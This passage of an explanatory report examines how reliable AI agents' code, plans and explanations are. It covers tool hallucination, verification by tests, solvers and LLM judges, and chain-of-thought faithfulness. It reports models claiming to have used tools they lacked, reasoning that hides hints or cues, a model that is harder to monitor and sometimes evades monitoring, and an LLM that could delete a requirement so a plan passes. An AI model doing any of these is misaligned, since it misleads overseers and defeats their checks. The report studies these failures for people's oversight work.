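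The simulation illustrates the trade-off but doesn't establish its size for current models. Several AUROC values come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model could be better at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models are better at expressing their confidence, even though they sometimes hallucinate more. They also acknowledge that the claim that models may be fundamentally unable to separate truth from error is a conjecture. Other researchers think that models represent the truth internally and that better methods could extract it.

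Teaching a model when to abstain is difficult partly because the training examples are fixed while what the model has learned keeps changing. Suppose a developer writes a training example about an obscure library. If the example's response is "I don't know" but the model has already learned the answer, the example trains it to withhold an answer it has learned. Supplying the answer instead trains the model to respond with unwarranted confidence if it has never learned that answer. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. They also cite evidence that post-training tends to make models overconfident, which erodes the calibration that pretraining produced.

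They propose that models express doubt in words instead of choosing between a confident answer and none. On this view, a wrong answer with an honest warning is not a hallucination. The warning must reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, since hedging every answer equally gives the reader no way to know which ones to doubt. This could work well for a person, who can treat "probably `credit_limit`" as a suggestion, but it helps less when an agent runs its own code. A comment in the lender's script that a filter may be wrong won't prevent the script from changing the wrong limits, so the surrounding software would have to stop the script when the model expresses doubt.

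### Calls to tools that don't exist

An agent faces the same choice between bluffing and abstaining when it lacks the tool for a job. If an employee asks the lender's agent to email customers about their new limits and the agent has no email tool, it should say so. Calling an invented `send_email` tool, or using an irrelevant tool as if it could send email, would be a tool hallucination.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested how training affects this behavior. They chose 296 tools and, with the help of an LLM, wrote two requests for each. In the first, the user asks for the tool by name, but the agent has no tools. In the second, the user describes a job that requires the tool, but the agent has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The agent cannot complete either task, so it should say that the tool is missing.

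The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The training data, reward and other settings were the same. The table's last column gives the average reward on separate tool-use tasks that the model could solve.

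| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Reward on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The incentive argument fits part of this result. Every training task came with the tools it needed, so training never rewarded the model for reporting a missing tool. But both versions had that incentive, and only one became much worse. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step.

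That reading is reasonable, but the two versions also differ in how much they learned. The reward rose by 0.23 for the version that reasoned and by only 0.06 for the other. Perhaps any training that made this model equally good at using tools would also have made it equally likely to use them. Comparing the two versions at the same reward would help separate these explanations.

The effect doesn't require training on tool use. When the researchers trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of math problems that involve no tools, its hallucination rates on both tasks also rose as it got better at math. Those problems all have answers, so this training gave the model no incentive to decline either.

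A general decline in the ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the results. The model trained to reason and then act scored only slightly lower on IFEval, a test of following instructions (59.8, down from 62.4), and it scored higher on a separate test of tool calling (23.5, up from 13.6). Ordinary benchmarks would therefore have shown a more capable agent that followed instructions nearly as well.

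### Reversing the effect

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model with the 90.2% rate. Telling it not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the rate only to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely, worked better. When the tool was missing, the better response was an admission that it was missing, and the worse one was a made-up result. When the tool was available, the better response used it, and the worse one was a refusal to help.

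This preference training reduced hallucination to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the reward on solvable tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. That reward was still higher than the 0.22 the model earned before any of this training, but the model also hallucinated more than it had then. Yin and colleagues go too far in concluding that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes an agent less useful, because they tested one kind of preference training on one small model. Other training methods may give a better balance.

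### Larger models

The reinforcement learning experiments used only the 7-billion-parameter model. For larger ones, Yin and colleagues compared existing versions with and without extra reasoning.

| Model | No tool: standard → reasoning | Irrelevant tool: standard → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
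| DeepSeek, 671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in every pair, but the jump from 34.8% to 90.2% is not typical. For Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, the increase in the first column is roughly ten more failures in 296 requests. Most of the pairs are separately trained versions, which may differ in more than reasoning. Qwen3-32B gives a cleaner comparison because it is a single model whose reasoning mode the researchers switched on and off. Its rates were about 4 points higher on each task with reasoning on.

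The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so the results can't be used to estimate the rate for a leading agent of late 2026. An LLM, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses, and the researchers agreed with the vast majority of the verdicts they checked by hand. Under its strict instructions, an answer given without any tool call counted as a hallucination if it could only have come from the missing tool. The first task also encourages the error, because a user who names a tool implies that it exists.

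Each test covers only one step. In a working agent, a call to an invented tool normally fails, as does an attempt to install a package that nobody has registered, and the error message gives the model a chance to correct itself. A made-up result is more dangerous because it triggers no error. When a user asked the untrained Qwen model to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, the model claimed to have used the tool and supplied a fictitious address. The lender's agent could likewise report that it had emailed every customer when it hadn't, and no error message would reveal the mistake.

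### Training compared with lookups

Training can reduce errors substantially, but in several of these experiments it also made the model less useful. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini but left most questions unanswered. After Spracklen and colleagues trained a model on valid package names, it solved fewer programming problems.

A lookup can avoid this trade-off because it supplies the missing fact. For example, adding search results to the prompt more than halved the rate of invented Python packages. But a lookup helps only if it returns the fact and the model uses it.

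Yona and colleagues argue that tools make awareness of uncertainty more important, because an agent has to decide when to search and whether to trust the results. They cite studies in which search agents used their tools far more often than necessary. They also warn that a low error rate may come from good search results rather than the model's ability to recognise its own limits, in which case errors could return when the search fails.

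Judging when to look something up matters more when each lookup is slow or expensive. The lender's agent can read the column names quickly and at little expense before every query, so its software can require that step however confident the model is. If the fact isn't written down anywhere, such as what an employee meant by "limits", the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know and ask.

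## What can tests, reviewers and formal proofs establish about generated code and plans?

The lender can test a script, scan it, have a person or a second LLM read it, or try to prove that it meets a specification. It needs these methods because it cannot look up whether a whole script obeys the lender's rules. The methods differ greatly in what a pass proves.

### Tests

Suppose the agent has written the function that decides whether the script may store a new credit limit:

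```python
def may_store(old, new, approvals):
    return new >= old or len(approvals) >= 2
```

The agent also wrote three tests, which check that the function allows a rise without approvals, blocks a cut with one approval, and allows a cut that both Chen and Okafor approved. All three pass. But the lender's rule requires approval from two different employees, and the function only counts approvals, so it also allows a cut that Chen approves twice.

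A passed test proves that the program gave the expected result on one input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Ruling out bugs by testing alone would require trying every input. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

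Tests can support a statistical claim instead. If n tests drawn at random from ordinary use all pass, the lender can be 95% confident that the failure rate in ordinary use is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for a thousand tests. This bound doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an attacker.

Generated code can contain errors that only an unusual input reveals. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, had LLMs write programs in Ansible, a language for configuring servers. One task was to set a system-wide variable by editing a file with lines of the form `key=value`. Some programs searched for a line starting with the variable's name but didn't include the equals sign in the search pattern, so a program that set `key` could overwrite the line for `keys`. Such a program would pass a test on a machine with no variable called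 `keys`.

### Rice's theorem

A program that reads the code instead of running it can't avoid this problem for all code. The reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953: if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever store an unapproved cut. For any program P, we could build a new one that first runs P in isolation from the database and then, if P finishes, stores an unapproved cut. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

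The theorem doesn't rule out proving that `may_store`, or a particular million-line program, obeys a rule. It also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and it doesn't apply to restricted languages in which every program finishes. Councilman and colleagues expect verification to be easier in languages built for a single purpose, partly because many of them can't express every possible computation.

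### Static analysis

Because of Rice's theorem, a static analyser for an ordinary programming language has to miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or leave some programs undecided. A rule that flags every database command that joins strings catches the lender's first, unsafe customer search, but it also flags a harmless command that joins two fixed strings. A rule that follows text from the web form to the database avoids this false alarm, but it may lose track of the text if the program saves it in a file and reads it back later.

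Designers can make an analyser sound for one type of flaw, so that a pass proves the flaw is absent, but such an analyser usually raises more false alarms. Most scanners don't offer this guarantee, so a clean result means only that the code matched none of their rules. In the CWEval experiment described earlier, CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the known flaws. A general-purpose scanner would also pass `may_store`, because it has no rule about how many of the lender's employees must approve a cut.

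### Human reviewers

A human reviewer who knows the rule might notice that the function counts approvals instead of people. But agents write code faster than people can read it, and reviewing Haynes's 156 working solutions at half an hour each would take about two working weeks. Councilman and colleagues considered it infeasible to inspect 1,260 short programs by hand and used tests to decide which were correct.

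Reviewers also need the right knowledge. Some of the Ansible programs tried to install the Python package numpy under a name that doesn't exist on Debian, a version of Linux. To notice this, a reviewer has to know both Ansible and Debian's package names.

Software can help reviewers by working out the consequences of the code. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) studied the policies that determine who may do what in a cloud system. LLMs explained these policies fluently but couldn't reason precisely about which requests the policies allowed. The paper's tool computes the allowed requests with fixed algorithms, and an LLM then simplifies the description. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

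This could help the lender check that its agent can read approvals but not create them. However, the simplified descriptions weren't always exact, with an average similarity score of 0.93 out of 1.

### LLMs as judges

A second LLM can review everything the first one writes, but it may make the same mistakes. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. Visitors can also buy credits for 60 cents that are each worth a dollar, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25%. A chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that this was not enough. The answer looks right because the visit costs $35.75 without credits, but with 15 credits it costs $35.34, which the senior can afford. Claude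 Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer to be valid.

LLM judges also disagree with one another. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had three leading models each judge three times whether an AI agent's run had broken a rule, and took the majority verdict as correct. One of those models, Claude 4.5 Opus, judging alone with a simple prompt, agreed with the majority on only 53% to 72% of runs on one benchmark, depending on the agent. The panel may have had better instructions, which would explain some of the disagreement.

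A judge can also give different verdicts on the same plan when it scores the plan more than once. In the repeated scoring by La Malfa and colleagues described earlier, the highest and lowest success rates for a task differed by 6.8 percentage points on average, or three to four of the task's 50 plans. More verdicts than that may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### Does adding more checkers help?

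Livshits argued in February 2026 that adding more checkers of this kind will not make generated code secure. In the arrangement he criticises, one program writes the code, another checks it and a third attacks it, and LLMs may fill all three roles. The most damaging vulnerabilities often require a long series of unlikely conditions, such as two requests arriving at the same moment. A search with a limited budget can follow only a small fraction of the paths through a large program, so it may find nothing even when a flaw exists.

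The defender is also at a disadvantage in this search. An automated attacker working for the defender must not damage the live system, while a real attacker can concentrate on one target indefinitely. Later models may also break code that withstands current ones.

Adding checkers helps only if they miss different flaws. Three checkers that each miss 20% of flaws will together miss 0.8% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they all miss the same ones.

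LLM-based tools can find some rare flaws, though Livshits is right that a search can't prove a large program has none. He cites reports by Anthropic and the security company XBOW that such tools have found unknown vulnerabilities in well-examined software. Some of that software had already undergone heavy fuzzing, in which a program receives huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and human experts had attacked some of it. Running these tools on new code before release should remove some of its rare flaws too.

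Attackers can use the same tools, so the lender would have to search for flaws before they do, and again whenever the models improve. It still wouldn't know how many flaws remained, because the reports count only the flaws the tools found.

### A proof in four steps

To prove something about `may_store`, the lender needs an exact rule and a program that can reason about it. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a set of formulas and searches for values that make them all true.

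1. *Write the specification.* Let n be the number of approvals and d the number of different employees who gave them. If the function allows a change, then new ≥ old or d ≥ 2.
2. *Translate the code.* The function allows a change exactly when new ≥ old or n ≥ 2. The translation also needs the fact that d can't exceed n.
3. *Prove or refute.* The solver looks for a case in which the function allows a change that breaks the rule, so new < old, n ≥ 2 and d < 2. It finds one: a cut from 5,000 to 3,000 with n = 2 and d = 1. One employee has approved the cut twice.
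4. *Repair.* The agent receives this counterexample and replaces `len(approvals)` with `len(set(approvals))`, which counts different names. A counterexample would now need d ≥ 2 and d < 2 at once. The solver reports that none exists.

The last result covers every pair of limits and every list of approvals, including those no tester would think of. The solver shows that the conditions contradict each other, without trying the cases one by one.

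Larger programs are harder to verify because they contain loops, which a solver may need help to reason about. Dafny, Verus (which works on Rust programs) and Lean let a programmer or an LLM supply this help as hints or as a full proof. A fixed program then checks the proof. This suits LLMs well, because the checker rejects a hallucinated proof step and the model can try again. The model can fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false one accepted unless the checker has a bug.

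Most generated code is in languages without such a checker. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) therefore describes a workflow in which LLMs translate a program, its documentation and the desired property into a language that has one. The resulting proof applies to the translation. The paper warns that this does not verify the original program end to end, because nobody has formally established that all the translations and the description of the program's environment are correct.

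### Astrogator

Councilman and colleagues built Astrogator to check Ansible programs against a formal query, a precise statement of the task in language close to ordinary English. Six LLMs each wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks, such as copying a file or installing a package, for 1,260 in total. The researchers tested them and judged 334 correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 |
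| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 (92%) |

Astrogator accepted 347 programs, of which 70 (one in five) were wrong, partly because only about a quarter of all the programs were correct. If half had been correct and Astrogator's error rates had stayed the same, about 92% of the accepted programs would have been correct.

One task accounts for 49 of the 70 wrong acceptances. The query was to copy a file from one place to another on a remote machine, but the programs copied it from the controlling machine instead. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both machines had the same file. Its output listed this assumption, so an attentive user could have rejected it. Seven other programs did something extra that the query didn't forbid, such as restarting a machine that didn't need it.

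Most of the 57 wrongly rejected programs failed because Astrogator's hand-built knowledge base contains only one answer where several are correct. For example, it contains a certain web address only with the ending ".git", so Astrogator rejected programs that used the equally valid address without it.

The researchers wrote all the formal queries by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often a user or an LLM would write the wrong query. Five of the six LLMs were small open models, and the sixth was a version of GPT-4. Newer models would probably write correct programs more often, but that alone wouldn't fix the gaps in the queries or the knowledge base.

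### ARC

ARC, which Amazon Web Services sells as Automated Reasoning checks, tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. First, an LLM translates the policy into logical rules, which a person can review. When an answer comes in, several LLMs separately translate it into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver then checks whether C must be true, given the policy's rules M and the premises:

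M ∧ P ⊨ C

ARC marks the answer as valid if it must be true. For the park question, the solver found the case with 15 credits, so ARC did not mark the chatbot's answer as valid.

In a later version of the paper, under the same title, An, Bayless and colleagues report that ARC exceeds 99% soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. This is a much weaker standard than never accepting a wrong answer. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%. The table shows their results on a set of questions about policies.

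| Checker | Soundness, by their definition | Approvals that were right | Valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, all three translations must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARC, without repeated translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

In its strictest setting, ARC approved 179 answers, 10 of which were wrong, and failed to approve 962 valid ones. The LLM judge approved more wrong answers, but it also approved nearly four times as many answers overall. The share of approvals that were right was almost the same for both, and the small difference could be due to chance. ARC's high soundness score therefore comes largely from approving so few answers.

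ARC has an advantage over an LLM judge because it returns each verdict with either the rules that justify it or a concrete counterexample, and another program can check these. If the solver works correctly, the wrong approvals must come from the translations or from errors in the benchmark's answer key.

### Solvers for plans and records of actions

The same combination of LLM and solver works for plans. La Malfa and colleagues have an LLM write a task in PDDL, the planning language described earlier, and a classical planner searches for a plan. If the planner or the validator reports a problem, LLM agents revise the PDDL and the planner tries again, for up to four rounds.

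Using a planner raised GPT-5.4's average success rate on four PlanBench tasks from 28% to 98%. Gemini 3 Flash already solved about 98% without a planner and gained nothing. On the hardest Sokoban puzzles, the planner lowered its success rate from 76% to 68%, and lowered the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The planner made little difference to either model on Natural Plan's scheduling and travel tasks. An LLM that can already solve a problem may still write a faulty formal description of it for the planner.

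The repair rounds also cost money if a large model directs each one. Mangannavar and colleagues trained a small model to choose the next repair. Its choices cost $0.004 per task, compared with $0.18 for GPT-5-mini, and its success rate was at least as high.

A solver can also check what an agent has already done. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. Ordinary code and an LLM extract simple facts from the record, such as the two dates and the total of $750. The solver then finds that the trip meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule.

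In Zhou and colleagues' tests, this method beat a plain LLM judge by 16.6% on average. But the correct labels were the majority verdicts of three LLMs, so the tests measure how closely the method agrees with those models. The lender would also need to run such a check before the agent acted, since proving an unapproved cut after it was made would be too late for the customer.

### What the specification leaves out

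Councilman and colleagues describe the remaining gap with two sets of programs: U, those the user would accept, and S, those that meet the specification. A verifier can prove that a program is in S, but the user wants one in U. If the specification requires only a file at a certain location, S includes programs that give the file the wrong owner or let anyone read it.

The proof about `may_store` has such a gap because the specification counts different employees but doesn't require that they approved this particular cut. If another part of the script passes in two approvals from last year's ticket, the function allows the cut and the lender breaks its own rule, even though the proof is correct.

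Translating ordinary sentences into logical formulas is difficult partly because many sentences have more than one reading. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined benchmarks that pair English requirements with formulas about the order of events, and removed 48.43% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. On the two most strictly filtered sets, its system translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences correctly. Translation can therefore be very accurate when the requirements are clear.

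Some policies cannot be written as exact rules. *interwhen* (2026), which uses LLMs to turn written policies into checking programs, gives "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of an informal guideline that is hard to check reliably. For policies with exact rules, it uses Lean to verify the checking programs, because inspecting them manually takes expertise and is especially hard when there are many rules.

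An output can also satisfy every written rule and still not be what the user wanted. In *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Hallucination-Free Requirements Reuse*, an LLM chose software requirements from a catalogue, and a validator enforced the catalogue's rules about which ones belong together. All ten final selections passed. For a small business's record-keeping system, the selection included every requirement in the author's reference solution, but these made up only 31% of the selection. The extras may be legitimate options, as the author believes, but the validator can't determine whether the business needs them.

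The gap is hardest to notice when one model writes both the specification and the program, as in the robot-planning system in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*. If the model misreads an instruction, the specification and the code can contain the same mistake, and the code will still pass the solver's check. In a second stage, the robot gathers missing observations, such as the state of a drawer. This can correct a wrong assumption about the room but not a misread instruction.

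Automatic repair can make the specification worse. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, the validator checks each plan against PDDL that an LLM wrote and may revise. Suppose the lender's PDDL requires a second approval that nobody has given. The planner finds no plan, and the LLM could get one that passes by deleting the requirement. The system's prompt instructs the LLM to watch for similar faults in the PDDL, namely loose goals and penalties in place of enforced constraints.

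Several methods help people find errors in a specification. ARC uses fixed templates to show its rules in plain English, so no LLM can misstate them. It also uses the solver to generate example cases, so the lender could see a case with two old approvals and object to it. Comparing translations by several LLMs exposes some ambiguities, but not a misreading they all share.

Livshits doubts that such reviews will work in practice, because programmers who accept an agent's changes without reading them are unlikely to read its specifications either. The person then becomes the least reliable part of the process. This objection is serious if every request needs a new specification, but the lender's rule on approvals is the same for every rollout. A compliance officer can review its formal version once, and the lender can prevent the agent from editing it.

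### Constrained decoding

Livshits would prefer to prevent flaws while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, the software that draws each token first removes those that would break a fixed rule. If m(x) is 1 for a permitted token x and 0 for any other, the new probabilities are

P′(x) = P(x) × m(x) / Σ P(y) × m(y)

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Suppose a model that is about to write a database command gives a probability of 0.90 to a token that would join strings, and 0.06 and 0.04 to two safe alternatives. With the first token removed, the alternatives get 0.6 and 0.4.

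The output now always obeys the rule, but the model has to continue from a beginning it gave a low probability, so the rest of the program may be worse. The rule may also block some correct programs. And the software needs access to the model's probabilities. La Malfa and colleagues note that recent commercial models don't reveal these, so a customer can use constrained decoding only if the provider supports it.

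Many security rules are hard to apply to half-written code because a missing check may still come later. Livshits therefore favors diffusion models, which generate a whole program at once instead of one token at a time. He says most vulnerability fixes change only one or two lines, so software could enforce many rules locally, for example by inserting a length check wherever a program reads from a list. He is arguing for a research direction, and the guarantee would cover only flaws for which somebody has written a rule.

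### Plan compilers

Harikumar's PlanCompiler restricts the model further by letting it choose only from ready-made building blocks. Harikumar tested it on 300 data-processing tasks. In one set of 50, designed to provoke mistakes about the structure of the data, PlanCompiler completed 44, while GPT-4.1 completed 20 and Claude Sonnet completed 26 when writing code freely. PlanCompiler was also cheaper, because a short plan needs far less text than a program. Its model calls for all 300 tasks cost $0.36, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude Sonnet.

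Harikumar designed both the system and the tasks, so the comparison favors tasks that fit the available blocks. The test software also replaced malformed connections between blocks with a simple chain before the validator ran. Current models might do better at free code generation than GPT-4.1 did.

The main limitation of this design is that it can't express many ordinary programs. A plan can't branch or combine two streams of data, and it can use each block only once, so it can't sort a table twice. Anyone who needs a new operation has to write and check a new block first.

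Even this closed set of blocks had a gap, because one block accepts any SQL query. The model sometimes used it to compute totals instead of using the block meant for totals. Those plans passed validation, but their results lacked a required column. If the lender's registry had a block for cutting limits that checked the approvals itself, no plan could use that block to make an unapproved cut. But the model could bypass the check if the registry also had a block that ran any SQL command on the live database.

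## Why is it hard to audit how a model reached its output?

A solver needs no information about the model that wrote the repaired `may_store` to prove that the code requires two different approvers. Generated code stays in a file, and anyone with the file can read it, run it or prove things about it, even if the model itself is opaque. A decision that the model makes directly leaves no code to inspect. Many accounts of "black box" AI do not distinguish these cases, although an auditor can check far more when there is code.

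### A script and a judgement

Suppose Maria Lopez's credit limit falls from 5,000 to 4,000 and she asks why. In one version of the lender's system, the agent wrote a script that contains this rule:

```python
if missed_payments >= 2:
    new_limit = old_limit * 0.8
```

The auditor can see that the customer missed two payments and that the rule cut her limit by a fifth. With one missed payment, the script leaves the limit at 5,000, so the second missed payment caused the cut. The same lines of code apply to every other customer, and the explanation would be equally good if a person had written the code.

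In the other version, the agent reads each customer's file and writes down a new limit. For Maria Lopez it writes "4,000", perhaps followed by "because of two missed payments". That explanation is also sampled from the model, and it doesn't give the auditor a rule to apply to the next customer. Another customer with two missed payments might keep their full limit.

The script shows how the system computed the limit, but not why the agent chose a cut of a fifth instead of a tenth, or why it opened the live database before the tests had passed. Code can also contain a judgement that nobody can inspect. If the script sends each customer's file to an LLM and stores the number it returns, an auditor can read every line and still not know why Maria Lopez got a limit of 4,000.

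The lender can often avoid the harder problem by having the agent write a rule instead of deciding each case. An auditor can then examine one text instead of thousands of separate judgements. This works only if someone can state the task as a rule, which is difficult for tasks such as deciding whether a customer's letter is a complaint.

### Parameters and stated reasons

A trained model computes its output from its parameters, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion of them. No single parameter stands for missed payments the way the variable in the script does, and the same parameters are also used to answer questions about chess and cooking. An auditor with all the parameters could recompute the probability of "4,000", but the calculation would be a very long series of multiplications and additions, none of them labelled as a reason.

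Reading the model's chain of thought is much easier, but its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, which is how accurately the stated explanation reflects what caused the output.

In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment testing whether the written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed what had influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another put it in fake metadata, and a third told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. In cases where the researchers confirmed that a model had used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the more troubling kinds of hint, such as the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average,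 so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also rewarded a model in training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned using the hint in less than 2% of cases. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer. Training on harder math and coding problems made the model's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

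Anthropic acknowledges that quiz questions with planted hints are unlike most work. The questions were also easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On a harder task, a model may have to write down the steps it relies on, which would make them more difficult to leave out.

### Other ways for reasoning to mislead

Hint-based tests check for only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds and matches each with a test.

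| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons that fit it | Add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the text and check whether the answers get worse |
| Steganography | The choice of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the text, keep its meaning and check whether the answers get worse |

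Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests, and the evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic report differ from each other. An auditor therefore can't use the published figures to tell which company's model gives more faithful reasoning.

### Information that arrives through tools

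An agent gets much of its information from documents and tool results, whereas the hint experiments put everything in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether a cue's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about which side the user preferred. The cue appeared in the same words in either the user's message or a tool result. An LLM then judged whether the answer took the preferred side and, separately, whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

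Roughly half of the answers followed the cue. Every model recorded the decision in its reasoning less often when the cue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when the preference was stated in a summary.

The share of all answers that follow a cue without any record of it is

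(share that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those with a record)

If half of the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision to follow it in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers follow the cue with no record of that decision. At the lender, the agent could raise a customer's limit because a note in the ticket system says she is a friend of the director, without mentioning the note in its reasoning.

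Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but in some cases because they omitted more cues from the user's message rather than fewer from tools.

The individual percentages are less reliable than the pattern. When Gema and colleagues used a second LLM as judge, it found more recorded decisions for every model, though the main findings held. Anthropic's 25% and 39% also depend on a judgement of what counts as a mention. Gema and colleagues made the tool call on the model's behalf, so their experiment doesn't cover information that an agent has decided to look for.

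### GPT-6 Astra

Chains of thought may be getting less informative in some of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

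These findings come largely from such adversarial tests. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, and Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model can therefore behave better and still be harder to audit. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has described a similar difficulty with Gemini 4 Argon, although the company considers that model's reasoning legible and informative.

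Models are also getting better at doing tasks without writing any reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested this with more than 30,000 questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5, working this way, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes, and that the length of task models can manage has doubled about once a year. Setting one customer's credit limit might take a person about three minutes. If a model can make such a decision before it writes anything, the reasons it then writes may have played no part in the decision.

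A network's design affects how much it can compute between tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which can pass its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

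### What explanations can still tell an auditor

An explanation can leave things out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a slightly different question. In one task, a model judged from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease. Other LLMs then predicted its verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

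(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 30%. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own workings that outsiders lack.

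But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to predict the model's behavior incorrectly. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the four men to save the four women.

A company that reviews a thousand decisions can learn a lot from explanations that are informative on average, but Maria Lopez is asking about one decision, and she can't tell from the text whether its explanation is misleading. Explanations are more useful as leads for an investigation. If the agent's reasoning mentions that a cut has only one approval, someone should investigate, but the lack of such a mention is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI says its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked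 Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitoring had been running.

Experiments give stronger evidence about causes than an agent's own explanation does. Sun and colleagues, for example, changed the code around a task and compared the results.

The lender's auditor may not have the full reasoning. Codex, for example, stores its reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block. Developers have reason to withhold the full text because competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to it, and cite a 2026 pilot in which developers shared raw reasoning with the evaluation organisation METR.

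### Runs that do not repeat

An auditor can check a spreadsheet by recalculating it, but repeating a request to an LLM can produce a different script each time. The outputs of most LLM services vary even at temperature zero, which turns off random sampling.

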